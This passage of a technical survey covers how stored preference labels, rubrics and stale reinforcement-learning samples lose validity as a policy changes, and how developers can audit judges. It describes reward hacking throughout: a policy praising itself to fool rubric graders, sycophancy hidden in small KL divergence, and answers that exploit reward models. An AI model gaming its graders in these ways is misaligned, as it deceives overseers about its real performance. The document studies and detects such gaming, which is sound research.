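Relabelling the old pairs is not enough. The old fine-tuned model learned to refuse questions about doses, so in many pairs both answers will be refusals, and neither will be good under the new principle. The developer could save money by keeping the old fine-tuned model and replacing only the labels and the reward model, but the policy would then have to find the better answers on its own during reinforcement learning.

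With a direct judge, the developer only has to change the judge's instructions for the next score to follow the new principle. The policy will still tend to refuse as it did before, so it needs more training in either design.

All of this is easier if the developer records which principle, document version and model produced each stored item. Without that record, the developer may have to regenerate everything.

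### Documents that companies keep revising

The 2022 principles were short instructions that Anthropic chose informally for research. AI companies now write much longer documents and revise them as their models and policies change. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes the constitution as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning based on principles.

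This shift probably makes it harder to regenerate only part of the data. Each label in the 2022 experiments came from one known principle. But if a model weighs several parts of a long document before it answers, a developer who revises one passage cannot easily tell which stored answers would change.

Claude uses the constitution to generate training data for its successors, so the model that wrote the data may be older than the model trained on it. *Claude's new constitution* does not specify whether Anthropic regenerates the data with its latest model for each new version or reuses existing data.

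Some of this data depends less on the policy's current answers. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training Claude on documents about its constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, all written by a language model. These texts resemble ordinary pretraining documents more than examples of how to answer a user. Updating the policy does not make them wrong, though changing the constitution can.

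Anthropic also trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This training reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour to zero in a quite different evaluation, where the model faced a dilemma itself while using software tools. Stored data can therefore change behaviour in situations that the data do not contain. This result comes from one evaluation, so it doesn't show how long such data would remain useful for later models.

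OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and describes a process for changing individual parts. It reports that the Model Spec has changed substantially since the first version, but this does not establish whether OpenAI regenerates older training data after each change.

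Changes to the document also make progress harder to measure. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which they call a living document. If a model learned from data based on an earlier version, a low score could mean that it learned poorly or that it learned the old rules well. Rule changes can also raise scores. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that a newer system followed the document significantly better than the best system of the previous May. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to better training, but acknowledges that rule changes may explain some of it. Scoring both systems against both versions of the document would separate the two causes.

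### Rubrics written for each prompt

A constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults, and a language model grades an answer on every criterion. The usual formula is

score = sum of (weight × grade) / sum of positive weights

where a grade is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Some graders also give 0.5 for a partial match.

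Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer that mentions this gets full marks even if it adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. If the rubric also awarded 3 points for leaving out irrelevant details, the answer with the extra detail would score 9/12, or 0.75, and an answer without it would still score 1.

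A fixed rubric can become less useful as the policy changes, even though each criterion remains correct. Rezaei and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far missing criteria can distort a training step. One step of the proof shows that the limit depends on how much the missing part of the score varies among the policy's answers. If a missing criterion has weight w and a share p of the answers meet it, the standard deviation is

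w × √(p × (1 − p))

This is 0 if no answers or all answers meet the criterion, and it is largest when half of them do. For example, Huang and colleagues found earlier that policies trained on rubrics began to praise themselves, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and that graders often accepted these claims. A rubric with no rule against self-praise works well as long as the starting model never praises itself, but the missing rule begins to matter once some answers contain self-praise and others do not.

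### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria at every training step. The current policy and a comparison model answer the same prompt. The comparison model is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers for differences that the rubric misses and turns those differences into about eight new criteria, which the grader uses alongside the human-written ones. The next step starts from only the human-written rubric, so the added criteria don't become stale.

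The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,500 general prompts with 15,528 human-written criteria. The first results column shows the average score on human-written rubrics for other prompts, and the remaining columns show win rates on two benchmarks.

| Criteria used in training | Score on other rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
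| No rubric training | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With criteria from the starting model's answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With criteria from comparing current and starting answers | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| With criteria from comparing current and previous answers | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Fixed rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared when the rate was adjusted for response length. Online criteria raised the adjusted rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points over fixed rubrics, which is a more realistic estimate of the benefit of online criteria than the 8-point increase in the ordinary rate.

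The row with criteria from the starting model's answers helps separate the effect of newer criteria from the effect of having more criteria. On other human-written rubrics, these criteria worked about as well as the online ones, so most of that gain may come from having more criteria. They did worse on the two benchmarks, which suggests that reading current answers helps. But o3-mini read only one answer at a time in that row, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading current answers.

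The team also trained on science and mathematics questions, where the benefits were small. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose from 36.2% with fixed rubrics to at most 38.1%, a difference of about four questions.

New criteria can introduce errors. Rezaei and colleagues mention an answer to the carbon dioxide question that says the limewater reaction is specific to that gas. They count this as a strength that the fixed rubric misses, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. If a model turned the claim into a criterion, it would reward a mistake, and normally no person would see the criterion before the policy learned from it.

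### Criteria that draw on search results

A judge may not be able to check a long research report from memory. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) address this in *DR Tulu* by giving information from web searches to the model that writes the rubrics. They trained an open 8-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations.

Before training, the team searched the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 used the results to write criteria that stayed in place throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read several of the agent's answers and the searches behind them, then wrote additional criteria. Some of these rewarded useful information the agent had found, and others penalised new faults, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look more accurate.

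To limit the cost of grading, the team kept only the added criteria whose grades varied most between answers. If half of the answers meet a criterion, its grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, and if 90% do, it is 0.3. The team dropped any criterion on which all answers received the same grade. The drawback is that if the agent later returns to an old fault, GPT-4.1 has to notice it and write the criterion again.

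Shao and colleagues first compared different kinds of fixed rubrics over 500 steps of training. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Fixed rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 54.8 |
| Criteria for each question, written without searching | 55.6 |
| Criteria for each question, written from search results | 56.7 |

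In a longer run, adding new criteria during training improved the average score on three of the benchmarks by up to 2 points over the best kind of fixed rubric, and the difference grew as training continued. The full method gained about 6 points on the same three benchmarks in its first 1,000 steps, so most of the improvement probably came from criteria written in advance, provided that they were specific to the question and drew on good sources.

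The method does not need a judge stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the agent from. After 1,000 steps the average score was 58.3, compared to 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that Qwen3-8B could compare several finished answers when it wrote new criteria, while the agent wrote each answer separately.

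Changing the criteria makes the training score harder to interpret. The score could stay level because the policy has stopped improving, or because it is improving while the criteria become harder. A developer needs a separate test with fixed criteria to tell the difference. Shao and colleagues used benchmarks for this and found that a higher training score did not always lead to better benchmark results.

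*Open Rubric System* (2026) has a model write a rubric for an even narrower purpose, comparing one pair of answers. The model first lists basic requirements for safety, following instructions and factual accuracy. It then describes how the two answers differ and bases its criteria on those differences. The model is prompted to write absolute standards that do not refer to either answer, which should make it harder to choose a winner first and invent reasons afterwards.

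*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) instead refines the rubric for each prompt over several rounds by comparing versions of it on synthetic pairs of answers. The resulting rubrics led to better policies, but each extra round adds computation, and the method repeats the whole process for every prompt. It also relies on a language model to compare answers, which may fail on complex code that the model cannot check by reading. The paper suggests running the code as an additional check.

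## Reusing scored answers during reinforcement learning

Rubrics and constitutions can stay in use for months, but in reinforcement learning the delay between scoring an answer and training on it is often only minutes or a few updates. If developers update the reward model in that time, the policy learns from a score that the current reward model would not give. If only the policy changes, the score can still be right, but the policy may now rarely write that answer, which mostly makes training slower or less stable.

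### Rescoring stored experience

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained simulated robots to walk and handle objects, using comparisons between short clips as Christiano and colleagues had done. Christiano's team used algorithms that train only on recent experience. PEBBLE stores the agent's past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it needs less new experience. But each action is stored with the reward that the reward model gave it at the time, and the reward model changes whenever new comparisons arrive.

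Suppose a robot discovers that falling forward earns 5 points, and does it 10,000 times. People then see some of these falls and rate them poorly, and the refitted reward model gives a fall 0 points. The buffer still contains 10,000 falls worth 5 points each, so the robot keeps learning to fall. PEBBLE prevents this by using the new reward model to recompute every reward in the buffer after each update. This takes some computation but requires no new judgments.

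The team tested rescoring on a four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons, with ten runs per variant. Rescoring significantly improved its walking, and a period of free exploration before the first comparison improved it further. The test covered only one task, and a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. Rescoring also cannot correct the reward model's mistakes. For example, if nobody has ever judged a fall, the new scores for falls may be as wrong as the old ones.

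### How PPO handles an old answer

When the score is still right, the age of the answer affects the gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the network. The gradient should reflect answers that the current policy writes. Old answers give a biased estimate because they include too much of what the policy used to write and too little of what it writes now. PPO partly corrects this by computing an importance weight for each token, usually called the ratio, and using it in the objective that training maximises:

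objective = the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

The advantage measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. The table shows the objective for a token that the old policy generated with a probability of 10%.

| Probability now | Ratio | Objective if the advantage is +1 | Objective if the advantage is −1 |
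|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 (clipped) |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 11% | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 13% | 1.3 | 1.2 (clipped) | −1.3 |

With a positive advantage, training makes the token more likely until its probability reaches 12%. Beyond that, the objective stays at 1.2, so the token no longer affects the update. With a negative advantage, the token stops affecting the update once its probability falls below 8%. Clipping never stops training from reversing a change in the wrong direction, so a token that has risen to 13% although its answer was bad still has its full effect on the update.

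The correction is incomplete, because a token's ratio ignores changes in the probability of the text before it. Correcting for the whole answer would mean multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and this product can become enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few old answers with very large weights can dominate an update. They could predict how noisy the updates would become from the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as

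(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If 99 answers have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 4, meaning the 100 answers count for about as much as four equally weighted ones. The team's method lowers the learning rate (the size of each update) when the effective sample size falls. With this method, training remained stable on answers up to 128 steps old.

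The advantage can also become outdated while the score stays correct. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant of PPO, generates several answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation. If the policy solves a problem in 30% of attempts, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.53. Once the policy solves it in 60% of attempts, a new correct answer has an advantage of 0.82, but a correct answer stored earlier keeps its advantage of 1.53.

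### Generating and training in parallel

Developers of large training systems accept these problems because waiting for fresh answers leaves hardware idle. In a synchronous system, training cannot start until the model has finished the longest answer in the batch, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Agents can take even longer, and *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that one round of software repair attempts can take more than 100 minutes. In an asynchronous system, some machines generate answers continuously while others train on finished ones and regularly send back new weights. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leaving more time between these transfers also makes it easier to spread a run across several data centres.

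In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much lag language models tolerate. A policy with 410 million parameters wrote between 1 and 64 batches of Reddit summaries, then trained on them one after another, so the last batch was up to 63 updates old. A fixed reward model scored the summaries, and a larger gold model measured their quality. With PPO, two batches worked almost as well as one, but quality fell as the number of batches grew. Online DPO, which trains on pairs of the policy's recent answers, tolerated lag best and was the only method to learn reasonably well with 64 batches. Larger policies tolerated more lag, but larger reward models did not help.

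The team then built an asynchronous system in which answers were only one step old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot reached a 57.2% win rate against human-written answers, matching synchronous training in 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, a smaller model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training.

Generation and training can also run in parallel without any lag. A trainer can process each answer as soon as it is ready, as long as it updates the weights only after the whole batch is complete. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that stays strictly on-policy and reports substantially higher throughput with comparable training results.

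### A limit on staleness

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, went further and let generation run without pause. When new weights arrive, the machines load them and continue their unfinished answers, so several versions of the policy may write parts of one answer. To control the lag, the system starts a new answer only if

(answers started so far − 1) / batch size, rounded down ≤ current version + maximum staleness

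Suppose each batch contains 1,000 answers, the policy is at version 10 and the maximum staleness is 4. The system can have started at most 15,000 answers. Training has used 10,000 of them, so at most five batches are waiting or unfinished. If the maximum staleness is 0, only the next batch can be in progress, and training is synchronous.

Fu and colleagues also changed PPO's clipping. Suppose an old policy gave a token a probability of 10%, and later updates have raised it to 13%. Ordinary PPO ignores this token if its advantage is positive, because the ratio of the new probability to the old one is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2. The modified version measures the change from the policy just before the current update, so training can raise the probability to 15.6% before clipping applies. It still multiplies the token's effect by 1.3 to correct for the old policy having generated it.

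The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 250 training steps. It scored 29.3% before training.

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary clipping | Modified clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | Not reported |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With ordinary clipping, a lag limit of 4 gave a worse result than no limit and left the model below its starting score. Training probably became unstable in that run, so the result is weak evidence about a lag of 4 in general. With modified clipping, accuracy changed little up to a lag of 8 and then declined.

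For their main experiments, Fu and colleagues set the limit at 8 for mathematics and 4 for code. Training took 14.8 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 31.1 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.0 and 51.1 hours for a synchronous version of the same system on the same number of machines. Final scores were within 0.2 percentage points of the synchronous version's for three of the four models and 1.4 points higher for the other.

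A single limit on delay does not distinguish the lag while the model writes an answer from the lag while the finished answer waits. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the two and uses both to decide which answers to discard. In mathematics experiments, this gave better validation results than training on every answer and kept most of the gain in speed.

### Answers 256 updates old

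Zheng and colleagues tested a much longer lag by storing each answer and training on it 256 updates later. They used each answer once. In the comparison runs, the answers were at most three updates old. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh answers | GRPO, old answers | M2PO, old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
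| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

GRPO scored between 2.6 and 10.6 points lower with old answers than with fresh ones. When the team removed clipping, the models at first learned much better from the same old answers, sometimes as well as from fresh ones, but then collapsed. So the old answers contained enough information, but clipping prevented GRPO from using it. Clipping affected only 1.22% of tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model's run, but many of them were words such as "Thus" and "verify", which appear where the reasoning could continue in different ways.

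The team's method, M2PO, limits the average change across a batch instead of the change in each token. It squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and leaves out the most extreme tokens until the average of the squares is at most 0.04. A ratio of 1.22 or 0.82 gives a square of about 0.04, so some tokens can have ratios further from 1 as long as most are closer. With the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO left out only 0.06% of tokens.

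These results show that very old answers can be useful, but not that they are as good as fresh ones. The table compares M2PO, the new method, on old answers with an older method on fresh answers, and M2PO might do better still with fresh answers. For each run, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks, which can hide a later decline. They simulated the lag, so the experiment did not measure any gain in speed.

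### Lag and learning rate

A lag of a given number of updates can be harmless in one run and ruinous in another, because the policy moves further when each update is larger. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates between transfers of new weights. They used two Llama models with no correction for old answers beyond GRPO's usual clipping. Stability depended on

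updates between transfers × learning rate

In the main experiments, runs stayed stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. A developer who doubles the interval should therefore roughly halve the learning rate.

Rewards often rose before a collapse, so early progress did not show that a run was stable. With 32 updates between transfers, training collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but remained stable for about 1,400 at 8 × 10⁻⁸. The threshold may differ for other models and tasks, so developers need to test their settings over the full length of the planned run.

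This may help explain a result that seems to conflict with the others. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to complete everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps. Splitting each batch into two updates, so that half the attempts were one update old, lowered the agent's success rate by 17.4 percentage points. But the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, which over two updates gives a product of 6 × 10⁻⁶, well above the level at which the Llama models collapsed. The change also halved the data behind each update and doubled the number of updates, and the team ran each variant only once, so the loss cannot be attributed to the age of the attempts alone.

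Other work finds advantages in reusing answers. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* reports matching leading models with 30 to 450 times fewer generated answers.

### Effects on oversight

Most of these experiments concern the stability and efficiency of training, not the quality of oversight. Fu, Zheng, Song, Pu and their colleagues all used programs that checked final answers or ran tests, so the scores stayed as accurate as when they were computed. When the policy's accuracy fell, it had failed to learn from correct feedback. We also can't tell from a run that tolerates a lag of 256 updates whether an old reward model can still judge the policy's answers.

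PEBBLE is relevant to oversight because rescoring changes which judgments the agent learns from. The work of Noukhovitch and colleagues is also relevant because they could compare a fixed reward model with a gold one. Training on older answers slowed PPO's progress, but at any given KL divergence from the starting model, the gold model rated the summaries about equally good however old the training answers were. So older answers did not make the policy exploit the reward model's errors any faster as it moved away from the starting model.

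Training on each batch several times saved more time, but the policy reached the same gold win rate at a higher KL divergence. The same happened when the team generated four answers per prompt and trained on only the best and worst, which made training 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version. In both cases, the policy ended up further from the answers on which the team had fitted the reward model, and the reward model's scores are probably less reliable there.

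Training on old answers can also change behaviour that the score does not measure. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* found that it favoured shorter responses, and that models could stop reflecting on their own reasoning when the data were very off-policy. Accuracy may not reveal such changes, so someone has to read the answers.

Lag matters most for oversight when developers correct the grader during a run. With a maximum staleness of 8, up to nine batches may be waiting or unfinished, so the policy could train on faulty scores for nine more updates. With answers 256 updates old, the fault could persist for hundreds of updates. Developers can avoid this by discarding the waiting answers or by rescoring them with the corrected grader, as PEBBLE does with its buffer.

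## Checking whether stored feedback still works

Some checks on stored feedback take almost no extra work, because the training software already logs the policy's drift and the score and length of each answer. Trusted judgments of current answers are more informative but take more work to collect. It makes sense to run the easy checks throughout training and use them to decide when to collect those judgments.

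### Drift from the judged policy

Most training runs log the KL divergence from the starting model. To check whether stored feedback still works, developers should instead measure the divergence from the model whose answers were judged. This is a different model if the team refitted the reward model halfway through the run, or if other models wrote the stored pairs. Developers therefore need to keep the weights of every model whose answers were judged.

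A harmful change in the model may produce only a small divergence. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 0.1% of its answers, and training raises this to 5%. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.15 nats, a small fraction of the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also objects that the divergence adds up changes in token probabilities whatever they mean, so a policy's tone can become sycophantic with little effect on the total.

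A large divergence can also be harmless. If the policy used to open 10% of its answers with a short summary and now opens 90% that way, the divergence is 1.76 nats. A harmful change of the same size, such as agreeing with users' mistakes 90% of the time instead of 10%, would produce the same divergence.

The danger is greatest when the judge makes rare but very large errors. Suppose it overrates one answer by 1,000 points, and the starting model writes that answer one time in a million. A policy that writes it 1% of the time has its average score inflated by 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses this case and concludes that a KL penalty does not solve the problem.

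The divergence measured on the model's answers can also stay flat while the model changes in other ways. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed a mathematics run in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* where it stayed flat while the probability the model assigned to the training prompts kept drifting. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the score and the KL divergence as the standard measures for monitoring training, and points out that both can look normal while quality falls.

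### How much of the old data still counts

Importance weights show how much information a stored dataset still holds about the current policy. The usual summary is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

Suppose we have 1,000 stored pairs from the model that opened 10% of its answers with a summary. The current policy does so 90% of the time, so an answer with a summary has a weight of 9 and one without has a weight of 0.11. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights.

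| Answers with a summary | Number of pairs | Weight of each pair | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 81 | 81% |
| One | 180 | 1 | 18% |
| Neither | 810 | 0.012 | 1% |

The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 65,800, so the effective sample size is 15. If the developer reweighted these pairs to estimate the judge's current accuracy and got 75%, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points.

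Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit that needs only the KL divergence. With n samples, the effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight. The logarithm of that average is another measure of divergence, which is never smaller than the KL divergence. Therefore

effective sample size ≤ n × e^(−KL)

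The KL divergence for a pair of independently written answers is twice that for a single answer. At 1.76 nats per answer, 1,000 pairs have an effective sample size of at most 30, and the actual figure in the example was half that. At 2.5 nats the limit is below 7, and at 6 nats it is far below 1.

A common rule of thumb is that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the original sample. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) cites this rule in a study of stroke treatment, where 44,894 patient records had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%. So a proposed treatment policy can seem to be supported by data from tens of thousands of patients when fewer than a hundred provide most of the evidence.

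The figure can be badly wrong if the stored data contain none of the answers the policy now prefers. For example, if no stored answer began with a summary, every pair would have the same weight of 0.012, and the formula would give the maximum of 1,000. Developers can catch this by checking that the average weight is close to 1.

The effective sample size can also be too pessimistic, because any change in wording affects the weights. A shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer, which limits 1,000 single answers to an effective 7, even if the policy has only swapped some synonyms. When the effective sample size is small, the judge may still be right, but the developer can no longer use the old labels to check.

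The effective sample size can also give early warning of a training collapse during reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on answers up to 10 updates old, the effective sample size collapsed first. Then the divergence between the policy that wrote the answers and the policy in training jumped, and accuracy fell. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effective sample size dropped below half the batch when the average shift was only 0.15 nats per token, because a few tokens had changed much more than the rest.

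### Scores, length and disagreement

The distribution of scores is more informative than the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the examples with extreme scores. A judge that approves nearly everything is also worth checking. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tracked a judge that graded images of people wearing chosen clothes. The judge failed the images on 11% of criteria at the start of training, 3% when the reward peaked around step 40, and 19% by the end. The paper concludes that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. The fail rate alone could not show this, because it also falls when the images improve.

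Growing answer length is similarly ambiguous. It is a reason to read some answers, but it doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained two copies of a model on mathematics problems, one graded by an AI judge and the other against an answer key. In both runs, the average test answer grew from 837 tokens to about 1,050. Padding earns no credit when answers are graded against a key, so the growth probably came from longer reasoning.

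Stress tests can separate the two explanations without new labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a method that alters the policy's answers during training, changing only the formatting in some and damaging the content in others. A sound judge's scores should change much more when the content is damaged. If the scores depend mainly on formatting, recent gains in score may reflect little real improvement.

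Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, find unusual answers using the list of numbers that represents each answer inside the reward model. They measure how far each new answer lies from the starting model's answers as a group, and flag those so distant that the starting model should produce them less than 1% of the time. In their experiments, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers and normal answers were not. They propose stopping a run early when the flagged share rises. The method requires a specially trained reward model, and it might also flag answers that show a useful new skill.

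Developers with several judges can watch how much they disagree, but Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove what the earlier ensemble example suggested, that disagreement cannot reveal an error all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, their scores are exactly what they would be if the answer were 2 points better. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part plus an independent part of its own. With J judges,

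variance of the average judge's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

If five judges share an error with variance 1 and each also has its own error with variance 0.25, their disagreement is 0.2 and their average has an error variance of 1.05. If they instead share no error and each has its own error with variance 1, they disagree four times as much, but the error variance of their average is 0.2. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judges are right, though growing disagreement is worth investigating.

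### Labelling a fresh sample

Checking whether stored feedback still works requires trusted judgments of the current policy's answers. To audit the judge, the developer has the policy write two answers to each of several hundred prompts, asks people to choose the better one without seeing the judge's scores, and counts how often the judge agrees with them. The prompts should come from the training set. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the results of training and predicted them much less well than its accuracy on training examples did.

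The number of pairs depends on how small a fall the developer wants to detect. If agreement falls from p₁ to p₂, the usual approximation is

pairs per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 75% to 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 pairs at each of the two checkpoints. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 1,250 pairs at each checkpoint, and detecting a fall to 50% takes about 55. If the developer knows the earlier figure precisely from a large test set, about 160 new pairs are enough to detect a fall to 65%.

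At the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 325 labels cost about $420. Labeling them takes one person five to six hours at a minute each, or 38 hours at the 419 seconds each that long answers to hard questions required. This is cheap compared with most training runs, but according to *Evaluation Blindness*, developers often omit such an evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

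*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines a new checkpoint each time the reward has risen by at least 0.05 since the last one examined, and always includes the checkpoint with the highest reward. The right interval depends on the scale of the scores. Auditing more checkpoints also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 23% for five independent tests at the 5% level. Testing each at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of pairs needed from 325 to about 485.

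Agreement between people and the judge can fall even when the judge has not become worse. Suppose the judge scores every answer at its true value, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the answers in each pair differ by 1 point, people agree with this perfect judge 73% of the time. If training makes the policy more consistent and the difference shrinks to 0.5, they agree only 62% of the time. Two people should label at least some of the pairs, because their agreement with each other would also fall if the answers had become closer in value. The developer should also have people compare current answers with those of an earlier checkpoint, since the policy may still be improving when the judge has become unreliable.

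A stronger AI judge can replace people in an audit, but its mistakes then distort the result. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the trusted scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges under test. They suggest using two trusted sources with unrelated mistakes, such as a program that checks answers and a separate AI judge. The developer measures each judge's errors against both sources and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels out the sources' noise.

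### Failures among the highest scores

An audit of random pairs can miss the answers that matter most in training. Suppose the judge scores 98% of answers correctly and overrates the other 2% by 2 points. Its average error is 0.04 points. About 13 of 325 random pairs would contain an overrated answer, so agreement would fall by at most 4 percentage points, which the audit would probably miss. But 50 answers to one prompt have a 64% chance of including at least one overrated answer, and training favours the answers with the highest scores.

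Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with that of a gold model. They first rescale both sets to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because shifting or stretching all the scores does not change which policy is best. Then they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on how similar the scores are within each set and between the sets. Two scores that differ by x can have a similarity of e^(−x²/2), which is 1 when they are equal and near 0 when they are far apart. Then

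MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose the gold model gives half of the answers +1 and the other half −1, while the reward model gives a fifth of them +2 and the rest −0.5. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared discrepancy is 0.568 + 0.694 − 2 × 0.545, or about 0.17, whereas identical distributions would give 0. The distributions differ because the reward model scores a small group of answers far above the rest, while the gold model splits the answers evenly between two scores.

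Wolf and colleagues measured the discrepancy on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps during 6,000 steps of training. The discrepancy fell at first, then rose again as the policy moved far from the starting model. This happened in all four rounds of their experiment, even though they retrained the reward model between rounds and the average scores grew closer. Scoring the answers with the gold model for this measurement took about 18 hours per run, compared with 35 hours for training.

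MMD can miss serious errors too, because it compares sets of scores without matching them answer by answer. If the gold model gave +1 to the good half of the answers and −1 to the bad half, and the reward model did the reverse, the MMD would be 0. It also needs numerical scores from the trusted judge, which pairwise labels do not provide. A simpler option is to reserve part of the audit for high-scoring answers. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and people compare the highest-scoring one with one chosen at random. If they no longer prefer the highest-scoring answers, the reward model is failing on the kind of answers that training pushes the policy toward.

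### A fixed judge that stayed accurate

Agnihotri and Kapoor checked a frozen judge against the answer key on all 25,600 answers in a training run. The judge, with about 27 billion parameters, read a mathematics problem and an answer and gave the probability that the answer was correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then left it unchanged while using it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. Qwen3-1.7B did not learn from the comparison with the answer key. Developers can run the same check in other training runs by including some prompts with known answers.

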